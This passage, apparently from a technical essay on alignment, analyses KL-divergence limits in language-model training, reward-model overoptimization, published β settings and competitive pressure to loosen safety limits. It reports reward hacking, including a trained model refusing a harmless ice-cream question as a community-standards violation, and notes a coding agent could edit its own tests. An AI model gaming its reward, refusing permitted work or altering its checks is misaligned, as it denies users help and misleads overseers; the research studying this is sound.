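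A language model can't sample from the tilted policy directly. To choose the next token, it would have to add up the weights of every possible continuation, and their number grows exponentially with length. Reinforcement learning approximates the tilted policy by changing the model, and best-of-n approximates it too. Yang and colleagues prove this for a simplified model that generates each token independently and receives a reward for each token. When n is set to exp(KL), the reward per token from best-of-n approaches that of the tilted policy as outputs get longer. In an example with three possible tokens and outputs of ten tokens, best-of-3 produced nearly the same mix of tokens as the tilted policy.

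Real models choose each token based on the previous ones. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens. The reward must still be a sum of local terms, which suits a penalty for repetition better than a reward for a correct proof. Their result also concerns divergence per token, so the total divergence between the two policies could still be considerable for long outputs.

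Balasundaram and Rameshwar also show that, for a single output, the two policies are identical when the reward is a constant plus a multiple of log u, where u is the output's percentile. Best-of-n weights outputs by uⁿ⁻¹, which equals exp((n − 1)·log u), so it is always a tilted policy whose reward is the logarithm of the percentile.

Two variants of best-of-n come closer to the tilted policy for the reward the developer actually has. One is soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, with each answer's chance proportional to exp(score/β). As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as β grows, it becomes a single draw from the base. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that soft best-of-n approaches the tilted policy as n increases, provided n is large enough for the outputs the tilted policy favors to appear among the draws. In one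 of the paper's examples, ordinary best-of-n is visibly worse than the best trade-off between reward and KL until n reaches about 50, while the soft version stays close to it.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces Best-of-Poisson, which has one setting, μ. The system picks a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, draws one more answer than that number, and keeps the best. Averaged over the random number, the chance that all the other draws fall below percentile u is exp(μ(u − 1)). This is exponential in u, like the tilted policy's weights when the reward is the percentile itself. For that reward, Khalaf and colleagues find that Best-of-Poisson's divergence exceeds the tilted policy's by at most 0.007 nats at the same average reward. The excess for ordinary best-of-n is also small, at most about 0.025 nats,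 so the main practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that μ can vary smoothly, while n must be a whole number.

### Where the true reward peaks

All of these gains are in the score that the policy optimizes, which is usually only a proxy for the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy optimizes a proxy. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies using best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

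One test question was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten sampled answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a true score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, the top answer was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a true score of −0.34. True scores for single questions change erratically as samples are added (at 30,000, an answer about potholes had a true score of 0.55), but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

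Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d = √KL. The true reward R, measured from the base's average, is

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). If a were 1 and b were 0.2, for example, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which is a KL of 6.25 nats or about 1,400 draws, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. The true reward returns to the base's level at four times the peak's KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls more slowly, returning to the base's level at about 7.4 times its peak's KL. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

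For small d, the best-of-n curve is nearly a·d, so it rises with √KL like the theoretical ceiling. Noise in the proxy lowers the slope. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward rises by a fixed fraction of any gain in the proxy. That fraction is the true reward's share of the proxy's variance. A proxy with as much noise as signal still gives 71% of the true gain that a perfect proxy would give for the same KL. But this kind of error can't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. A proxy might have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers become very long. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the true reward fell less.

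Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for both the rise and the fall. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Some changes to a policy, such as a new habit of phrasing, increase KL without affecting the reward. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL isn't a fair way to compare how hard different methods have optimized. A KL budget that is right for best-of-n could therefore be much too strict for reinforcement learning.

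The researchers' results weaken the case for relying on a KL penalty for protection. With the penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but not a higher true reward. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, which the researchers could also have achieved by stopping early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They ran their other reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty, though the training algorithm itself limited how far each update could move the policy.

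### Later measurements

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train a language model on preference data without one, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fits their results. When win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the true reward, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length during training changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

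Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no simple formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain grows as the square root of either the KL budget or log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They argue that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the highest-scoring of the compared answers, and the expected maximum of 2M normal scores is at most √(2·log 2M) standard deviations.

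In this model, divergence beyond roughly log(2pM) nats is useless, where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, this limit is 13.3 nats if every answer suits every prompt and 6.4 nats if one in a thousand does. These figures are rough because the model treats the rewards of different answers as unrelated, while a real reward model learns patterns that carry over to new answers.

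Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by repeating the 2022 design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80%. The experiment therefore shows that returns to data diminish steeply, but it doesn't establish the exact formula.

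### Finding the best n

A developer who knows where the peak is can stop there. Khalaf and colleagues offer a procedure called HedgeTune for finding it. The developer collects a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores, perhaps by paying for a slower and more accurate judge, and converts the proxy scores to percentiles. If r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, the true reward from best-of-n stops rising where

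∫ r(u)·(1 + n·log u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. HedgeTune solves this equation for n. The corresponding condition for soft best-of-n is easier to interpret: among the outputs the system currently selects, proxy percentile and true reward should have zero correlation. While the correlation is positive, stronger selection still helps.

The first test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt. The researchers made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. When the reversal affected the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned β beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from roughly n = 50 onward. At n = 50, at least one draw falls in the top 5% about 92% of the time, and ordinary best-of-n then always picks an answer from that group.

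The second test followed Gao and colleagues' design, with 800 prompts, 12,600 answers to each, and small proxy models trained on up to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs the true reward peaked and then fell, and the researchers found the best setting by an ordinary search over values. In others the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, and the best setting was no selection. Aminian and colleagues also find that soft selection helps most when the proxy is poor.

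HedgeTune relies on the true reward having a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that any true reward has at most one turning point as n increases, but this is too general. Suppose an answer is good (a true reward of 1) only if its proxy score is between the 50th and 60th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. The success rate then peaks at 11% at n = 2, falls to about 1.4% at n = 12 and rises to 63% at n = 1,000. It has two turning points, and a developer who stopped at the first peak would miss most of the benefit. The theorem does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises.

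Rare disasters are a bigger problem for this kind of tuning, because a few thousand scored outputs are very unlikely to include one. The n that works best on average could still be too high to be safe.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The √(2·KL) ceiling depends on high scores being very rare under the base distribution. Heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they grow, violate this condition and make catastrophic Goodhart possible.

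Suppose the chance that the proxy overrates an output by more than t points is 1/t³. An error above 10,000 then has a one-in-a-trillion chance under the base, and errors that large average 15,000 points. A policy that produces such an output once in a thousand tries, and otherwise copies the base, raises its average proxy reward by 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. Normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation would require about 150 nats for the same gain. The policy can lower its divergence further by choosing more extreme errors less often. If it produces errors above a million once in 100,000 tries, it gains the same 15 points for 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can get the same gain with ever smaller divergence for every heavy-tailed distribution. The true reward stays at the base's level because almost all of the policy's outputs are ordinary.

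A KL penalty doesn't guarantee this outcome. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the divergence is more likely to grow large too, which may allow true gains. They are more pessimistic about cases where developers adjust β to keep KL near a target. In their toy model, the policy can make its rare errors more extreme and still stay within the target if the quality of its other answers falls back toward the base policy's.

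A quantilizer with a very small q can also end up no more useful than its base if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues study a system that accepts only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, which amounts to a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have much heavier tails, the average true reward approaches the base's average as the threshold rises, because a very high score almost always comes from an ordinary output with a huge error. If the errors have sufficiently thin tails and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward instead grows without limit.

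The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to have light-tailed errors. When they scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the scores were close to normally distributed. For random strings of tokens, the scores were also close to normal with a smaller reward model but ambiguous with Starling. Light tails guarantee gains in true reward only if errors are independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. Future rewards might also come from real-world quantities like income, which are often heavy-tailed. Developers can rule out the extreme case by using a reward with a fixed maximum.

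### What a looser limit is worth

When scores are roughly normally distributed, the first few nats of divergence bring the most benefit per nat. The first 2 nats can raise the average score by two standard deviations, the next 2 by another 0.8, and the 2 from 48 to 50 by only 0.2. A developer who wants better everyday answers therefore loses little by setting a fairly tight limit on divergence.

When success is rare and all-or-nothing, however, each extra nat is worth about as much as the one before. For the one-in-a-trillion plan, the chance of success is about 8% at 2 nats, 39% at 10 and 74% at 20. A tight limit therefore gives up most of the value, so developers who want discoveries have a stronger reason to loosen it than developers who want a pleasant assistant.

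These gains are real only while the proxy is accurate. Past the peak in true reward, a looser limit raises the proxy score and the drift from the base but lowers the true reward, so even a developer with no interest in safety should tighten it. To gain more than the peak allows, the developer has to improve the proxy. Collecting more comparisons of the base's answers is a slow way to do this. If the gain grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

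Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes may work much better. Gao and colleagues calculate that training in k rounds, with a new proxy for each round, adds b·d·log k to the true reward. By their formula, five rounds would make the peak five times as high, at 25 times the KL. They did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail if the rounds are too short. Aouad and colleagues' limit doesn't rule out this gain, because their proof assumes that developers choose which answers to compare before learning anything about the rewards.

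## How the strength of the limit is chosen in language-model training

A developer could use curves like those in the last section to find the best amount of divergence for a given proxy, but measuring them requires a trusted judge and many training runs. In published accounts, researchers use a simpler procedure, trying a few values of β and keeping the one that gives good results. The β they report is hard to interpret, because the same value can keep one model close to its base and barely restrict another.

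### In the reward or in the loss

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted the penalty from the reward. For an answer y to a prompt x, their OpenAI team trained GPT-2 on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log(policy(y|x) / base(y|x)).

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the software can penalize each token for its share of the divergence. *Safe RLHF* (2023) does this and adds the reward model's score at the last token. Because training aims to maximize the total reward, the penalties on unusual text also discourage the earlier words that led to it.

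*DeepSeekMath* (2024) moved the penalty from the reward into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. It introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Keeping the penalty out of the reward simplifies this comparison. It also means that each token's penalty reflects only its own departure from the base, not any unusual text it leads to.

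Standard GRPO divides each score's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, but it does not divide the penalty. If 64 answers to a question each earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half are right and about 0.12 when only one is. Dividing by the smaller number magnifies the reward, so the penalty with the same β is only about a quarter as strong relative to the reward on the harder question. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a version of GRPO without the division, which avoids this effect.

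### Estimating the divergence

Computing the exact KL divergence would require summing over every possible answer, so the software estimates it from the tokens the policy has just written. Let w be the base's probability for one of these tokens divided by the policy's. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes three common estimators, called k1, k2 and k3. The table applies them to a choice between two tokens, A and B. The policy picks each token 50% of the time, while the base picks A 25% of the time and B 75%. The true divergence is 0.144 nats.

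| Estimator | Formula | If the policy writes A | If it writes B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log w | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| k1, with negatives set to zero | max(0, −log w) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.347 |
| k2 | ½(log w)² | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| k3 | w − 1 − log w | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

The first estimator is right on average but noisy. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) sets negative values to zero, as a popular implementation does. This reduces the noise but biases the estimate, more than doubling it in this example. GRPO uses k3, which is also right on average and is less noisy.

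However, a penalty in the loss acts on the model through its gradient, and the gradient of k3 is biased. For a token the policy has written, w is its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the policy. The true KL divergence pushes the token's probability down with a strength of −log w, while k3 pushes with a strength of 1 − w, which never exceeds 1. If the policy has made a token a trillion times more likely than it was under the base, the correct push is 27.6, but k3's is just under 1, almost the same as for a token that has become 100 times more likely.

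In the other direction, k3 pushes far too hard. If the policy writes a token that is a thousand times less likely than under the base, k3 pushes the token's probability back up with a strength of 999 instead of the correct 6.9. On average, k3's gradient is that of KL(base || policy), the divergence with the two distributions swapped. This divergence is large when the policy almost stops doing something the base often does, but it can stay small when the policy does something the base almost never does. A policy that takes a forbidden action half the time and otherwise copies the base has a divergence of only about 0.69 nats, no matter how rare the action is under the base. A GRPO penalty computed this way therefore gives much less of the protection that made KL attractive for safety.

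*DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the problem by multiplying k3 by the ratio of the sample's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. The gradient then matches the true one. DeepSeek made the change to stabilize training, because the very large pushes had produced noisy updates that degraded the model's samples.

### Answer length and reward scale

The total divergence of an answer is the sum of its tokens' divergences, but software often averages over tokens. GRPO divides both the reward term and the penalty by the length of the answer, so the balance between them stays the same. If a system subtracted the average divergence from the full reward, a β of 0.1 on a 1,000-token answer would be only as strong as a β of 0.0001 applied to the total.

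Stating a limit as an average per token can also make it look tighter than it is. *Pixelis* (2026), which describes an agent that reasons about images, aims for a divergence of 0.15 nats per token. That comes to 15 nats over 100 tokens and 1,500 over 10,000. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that per-token penalties became popular as reasoning models began to write longer answers, for which the difference between the average and the total matters most.

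The scale of the reward matters as much as β. If a developer multiplies every score by ten and leaves β alone, the penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the reward. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the base's answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a later OpenAI project, the difference between two summaries' rewards was instead the log-odds that people would prefer one to the other. A summary that scores one point higher than another should therefore win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher should win 95%. The researchers also shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change the balance with the penalty.

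When the reward is unusual, β can be far outside the normal range. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) uses coefficients of 5, 50 and 500 because its reward, a negative squared error, is large. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the reward comes from comparing a teacher model with an earlier version of itself. The scale of this reward is unknown and differs between teachers, so the researchers conclude that no single coefficient can be set in advance, and they adjust it during training.

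### Steering toward a target

Even with a fixed reward scale, β doesn't determine how far a policy will move. Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the resulting models hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each step:

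new β = old β × (1 + 0.1e), where e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2.

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, β rises by 1% in a step. At 12 nats or more it rises by 2%, the most the rule allows, so β doubles in about 35 steps if the policy stays that far over. The researchers used targets of 10 nats for making stories more cheerful and 6 for making them more descriptive. For summaries they went back to fixed coefficients.

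A controller in effect turns the penalty into a budget, and β can then vary widely. The one in *Pixelis* can set it anywhere from 0.001 to 100. Controllers can also react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run that began with β at 0.05, where the reward started to fall midway. The policy had already moved so far from the base that the penalty outweighed the reward.

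In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert says that researchers have since gone back to small fixed coefficients or, for many reasoning models, use no KL term at all. Researchers usually choose a fixed coefficient by trying several. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI's team chose theirs "in an ad-hoc way" to reach a range of divergence they considered reasonable.

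Developers can also limit divergence by ending training early, either when KL reaches a chosen value or when results stop improving. Meta used the second method for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), which it trained for 200 to 400 iterations while checking results on prompts held out from training. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised true reward no more than stopping early did, which suggests that the choice between a penalty and early stopping may not matter much, at least for a reward model like theirs.

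### Moving the reference

A published β is also hard to interpret without knowing which model the penalty refers to. *Safe RLHF* trains in rounds, and in the second round the reference is the model from the first. Since updating the reference weakens the limit, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested whether lowering β alone would work as well as its own method, which updates both the reference and the reward model. Lowering β improved the final score, but by less than the full method did.

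Other systems update the reference continuously. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a running average of the policy's past versions. The baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch of answers. As in the rounds that Zhang and Zhang analyzed, such penalties limit how fast a model changes but not how far it eventually moves from its original base.

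### Published values

The table lists settings from published work. The last column gives 1/β, the number of nats that one more point of reward adds to an output's log-probability at the exact optimum. This assumes a fixed reference and a correctly estimated penalty on the total divergence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant. *SuperHF* (2023) compares a new training method with standard reinforcement learning, and the table shows the value for standard reinforcement learning. *DAPO* (2025) and *UloRL* (2025) are recipes for training reasoning models.

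| Source | β | Reward scale, where stated | Nats per point of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | 0.1 | Mean 0, variance 1 | 10 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 0.03 | Mean 0, variance 1 | 33 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 0.05 | Log-odds of preference | 20 |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | 0.02 in most runs | Human summaries average 0 | 50 |
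| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 0.02 | Log-odds; human answers average 0 | 50 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 0.001 | Log-odds of preference | 1,000 |
| *Llama 2*, 7 and 13 billion parameters | 0.01 | Whitened (rescaled to a standard spread) | 100 |
| *Llama 2*, 34 and 70 billion parameters | 0.005 | Whitened | 200 |
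| *SuperHF*, best value tried | 0.2 | | 5 |
| Open-instruct training code, in Lambert | 0.05, in the loss | | 20 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by domain; weak or zero for mathematics | | |
| *Target Policy Optimization*, school mathematics | 0.001 | | 1,000 |
| *DAPO* and *UloRL* | No KL term | Right or wrong, with adjustments | No limit |
| GLM-5, Kimi K2 to K3 and TMax, in Lambert | No KL term | | No limit |

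The OpenAI and Anthropic values date from 2022 or earlier and apply to models much weaker than the ones those companies now sell. The 2026 entries come from academic work and from developers of open models.

### What these values would permit

Each nat in the last column multiplies a probability by about 2.7. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, an answer's probability relative to one that scores a point lower can rise by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is more than enough to make a one-in-a-trillion answer common. The factor is about 10⁸⁷ for the larger Llama 2 models and about 10⁴³⁴ for Anthropic's assistant. A thousand nats would be enough to specify 92 tokens in a row, each picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000.

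Real training stops far short of this. Anthropic's researchers report that the divergence was typically below 100 nats. At 100 nats, their penalty lowers the reward by only a tenth of a point. If two answers differed by that much, people would prefer the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. The researchers thought the penalty probably had very little effect and "might actually be wholly unnecessary". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a β of 0.05 led to divergences of 14 to 19 nats. If scores under the base were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, the optimum for that β would have been 200 nats away.

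Ziegler and colleagues measured how much less reward a trained policy earned than the ideal policy at the same divergence from the base model. They used a task with a known reward, a classifier's score for how positive a text was, and estimated the ideal policy by drawing many continuations from the base model and reweighting them. After training on two million continuations, the trained policy still earned clearly less than the ideal one, but further training closed most of the gap, so the shortfall came largely from too little training.

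Training can reinforce only what the model already produces. The Llama 2 models produced between 100,000 and 205,000 answers during training, in batches of 512. An answer with a base probability of e⁻²⁰⁰ won't appear among them unless training has already moved the policy most of the way toward it. Anthropic's researchers found that reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL throughout training, and took this as a sign that the policy was still making small changes around its starting point.

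When β is very small, the length of training and the size of the updates limit the model's drift from its base more than the penalty does. Training the same model ten times longer with the same published β may therefore let it drift much further.

### What developers tune for

Most of the evidence on choosing β concerns the quality of the trained model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked people to rate answers from models trained with different values of β. Ratings were poor at 0 and at 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. For summaries, the researchers likewise trained policies with a range of values and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones, which showed where overoptimization began.

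Others choose the strength by the reward itself. *SuperHF* tried ten penalty coefficients between 0 and 0.4. The average score was −2.86 with no penalty, −2.77 at 0.1, −1.85 at 0.2 and −2.13 at 0.4. Removing the penalty lowered the score because training became unstable, though in theory it should raise the score, which is what training optimizes. The sweep may make the middle values look better than they are, since the researchers kept the other settings from their best earlier run instead of retuning them for each coefficient. Without a penalty, the model trained with the paper's own method also learned to exploit the reward model. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, the trained model replied that the conversation violated community standards and could not continue.

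Stability matters in newer systems too. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* collapsed without its penalty when the only reward came at the end of a task, and its error rate rose during training. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which covers agents that operate apps and websites, adds a practical reason to keep a penalty. It tested whether results on recorded tasks, which take fewer resources to run, could predict success on live ones. The correlation was 0.63 for models trained without a penalty and significantly stronger for models trained with one. The unpenalized models also lost much of the variety in their behavior.

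These are reasons to want a model that trains reliably and pleases its users. Meta, for example, gives training stability and less reward hacking as the benefits of the penalty in Llama 2. A developer who started from a tolerated probability of harm would do a different calculation. Suppose the base produces some catastrophic output once in a billion tries, the developer will accept once in a million, and the reward model might score that output R points above the base's average. The exp(1/β) rule then requires

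β ≥ R / log(1,000) ≈ 0.14R.

β must be at least 0.14 if the output scores one point too high, and at least 0.72 if it scores five points too high. Apart from the 0.2 in SuperHF's sweep, every value in the table is below 0.14, and Anthropic's is lower by a factor of more than 100. With a β of 0.72, a model would gain little from training on a log-odds reward. InstructGPT's ratings were poor at a β of 2, though OpenAI's best values were lower than 0.72 by a factor of about 36. The calculation also requires knowing the base model's probability of a catastrophic output, which is hard to measure.

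### Reasoning models without a KL term

In RLVR, where a program checks the answers, many developers have dropped the KL penalty. DAPO's training objective omits it, and so does UloRL's. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), which also uses DAPO, justifies this on the grounds that a model may acceptably diverge from its starting point while it learns to reason. A model that has to write thousands of tokens of working before it answers will end up far from a base model that rarely did so, and a penalty would discourage the change the developer wants.

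DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, and found that different domains benefited from different penalty strengths. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none could give better results.

Lambert reports that this practice has spread to models that use tools. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the published recipes for Moonshot's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert's own team found that a small penalty made collapses less severe in TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has none. Lambert's general explanation is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. This is plausible for a mathematics problem with one right answer, but less so for a coding agent that could edit its own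 tests.

These recipes still limit how much the model changes at each step. DAPO, like most methods, clips its updates, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion at once. DeepSeek ignores low-scoring answers if the current policy has moved too far from the policy that generated them. Lambert describes newer methods that measure this gap more directly, because it often causes failures in long tasks with many tool calls. But these limits only restrict change from a recent version of the model, so small changes can add up. If a token's probability can rise by about 20% per update, a hundred updates can make the token 80 million times more likely.

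Training without a penalty doesn't always take a model far from the base. Lambert shows a run of an open 7-billion-parameter model with β at zero, in which the divergence rose at first and then fluctuated without growing out of control. He also cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that when several solutions earn a high reward, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to find one close to the starting model. This gives some protection when an ordinary solution exists. But if the only way to score highly is to do something the base would almost never do, even the closest solution is extreme, and without a penalty nothing in the objective discourages it.

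## The competitive cost and the pressure to loosen the limit

A developer who limits divergence competes with others who have dropped their KL terms, and is unlikely to keep the limit if it drives away too many customers. The idea that safety puts a developer at a disadvantage comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), he argued that an aligned system needs extra code and testing, and that its builders can't always use the fastest method. He predicted that a careful project would take at least 50% longer than one that cuts every corner, or two years longer if that is less. His evidence comes mostly from other kinds of engineering. NASA, for example, wrote almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the cost per line.

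Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, popularized the term "alignment tax", according to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*. In a 2019 talk, posted as *AI alignment landscape* (paulfchristiano, 2019), he used it for what is lost by insisting on an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants when a more competent one is available. His definition covers lost ability as well as the delay that Yudkowsky estimated, and a limit on optimization can cause both.

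### What the limit costs

The most direct disadvantage of a limit is lower reward. If scores are normally distributed under the base, a policy limited to 2 nats of divergence from it can raise its average by two standard deviations, while a rival at 4 nats can raise it by 2.8. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* measures such gaps by the extra computing needed to close them. Here the limited developer can close the gap by drawing three answers and keeping the best, while its rival draws one, which is a tax of 200%. But selecting the best answer adds divergence and brings the total to 4.1 nats, so the developer catches up only by exceeding its own limit. If the limit covers the whole system, extra computing can't recover the lost reward.

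Building a quantilizer by sampling also adds computing costs. At q = 0.1, a developer needs about ten draws per answer, whereas a rival that has trained similar behavior into its model needs one, so the alignment tax is 900%. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* warns that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who reach a model through a software interface can easily switch. Its example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The two rivals were used more widely, though they differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways.

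A limit can also slow improvement. A rival without a limit can train in rounds, each starting from the last round's policy, and move as far from the original base as it likes. A developer with a fixed KL budget eventually uses it up, and must then verify that the new model is trustworthy enough to serve as the next base. If verification takes three months and a round of training takes one month, the rival completes four rounds for each of the developer's.

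A patient or wealthy developer can accept delay and expense but still can't get the agent to do a task that the limit rules out. At q = 10⁻⁶, the one-in-a-trillion plan from earlier succeeds at most once in a million attempts. markovial and Dakara describe two extremes, "No Tax", where alignment doesn't reduce performance, and "Max Tax", where it eliminates performance entirely. They expect the truth to be somewhere in between. A mild optimizer's tax depends on the task. It is low for everyday writing, where the first few nats bring most of the gain, and close to the maximum for discoveries the base almost never produces.

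### Why the setting is easy to erode

The strength of the limit is usually a single number that a developer can change in seconds. Loosening it brings a gain that shows up in the next round of tests. It also makes more likely something that has probably never happened, so no ordinary test will detect the added risk. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* makes a similar point about safety costs in general: before an accident, developers find it easier to imagine a faster rival, or precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, than the accident itself.

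Practical advice can have the same bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a β between 0.05 and 0.3 for most settings and notes that a lower value reduces the alignment tax but may sacrifice safety. The same list of advice tells developers to stop training when the tax becomes too high, typically at a 2–5% drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but gives no comparable threshold for lost safety.

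Suppose two companies sell agents that plan maintenance for power grids. Both agents are quantilizers with q = 0.1 and the same base, which proposes a catastrophic plan once in a billion tries. Each agent makes 10,000 plans between releases, and one company halves q at every release.

A plan from the looser agent then outscores a plan from the stricter one 75% of the time. Half of the stricter agent's plans come from the lower half of the fraction it keeps, and the looser agent always beats those. It beats the other half 50% of the time. The table shows what happens if the company keeps halving q while its competitor stays at 0.1. Gains are in standard deviations above the base's average, for normally distributed scores.

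| Halvings | q | Average gain | Wins against q = 0.1 | Chance of catastrophe per release, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.75 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.06 | 75% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 0.025 | 2.34 | 87.5% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 0.0031 | 3.04 | 98.4% | 0.32% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 3.96 | 99.95% | 10% |

The stricter company will probably not stay at 0.1 for long. If it halves q as well, the two are equally competitive again, but at twice the risk. After ten such rounds, neither company has an advantage, and the limit on catastrophe is about a thousand times looser for both. Their customers get better plans, provided the score is still a good guide to quality. But the incentive to lower q further hasn't weakened much. Each halving adds less to the average score than the one before, yet a company that halves q still wins 75% of comparisons against a competitor that hasn't.

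A company gets little warning from experience. Even if catastrophes are as likely as the bound allows, it has about a 90% chance of getting through the original release and the first nine halvings without one. The tenth halving then adds about as much risk as all the earlier releases combined.

The compute needed for sampling would slow this race, because each halving of q doubles the number of draws per plan, which would rise from 10 at the start to about 10,000 at the end. A company that trains its model with a KL penalty doesn't need more draws as it loosens the limit, and halving its setting, β, squares the ratio cap instead of doubling it. With a reward between 0 and 1, going from β = 0.1 to β = 0.05 raises the cap from about 22,000 to about 490 million.

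### The race model

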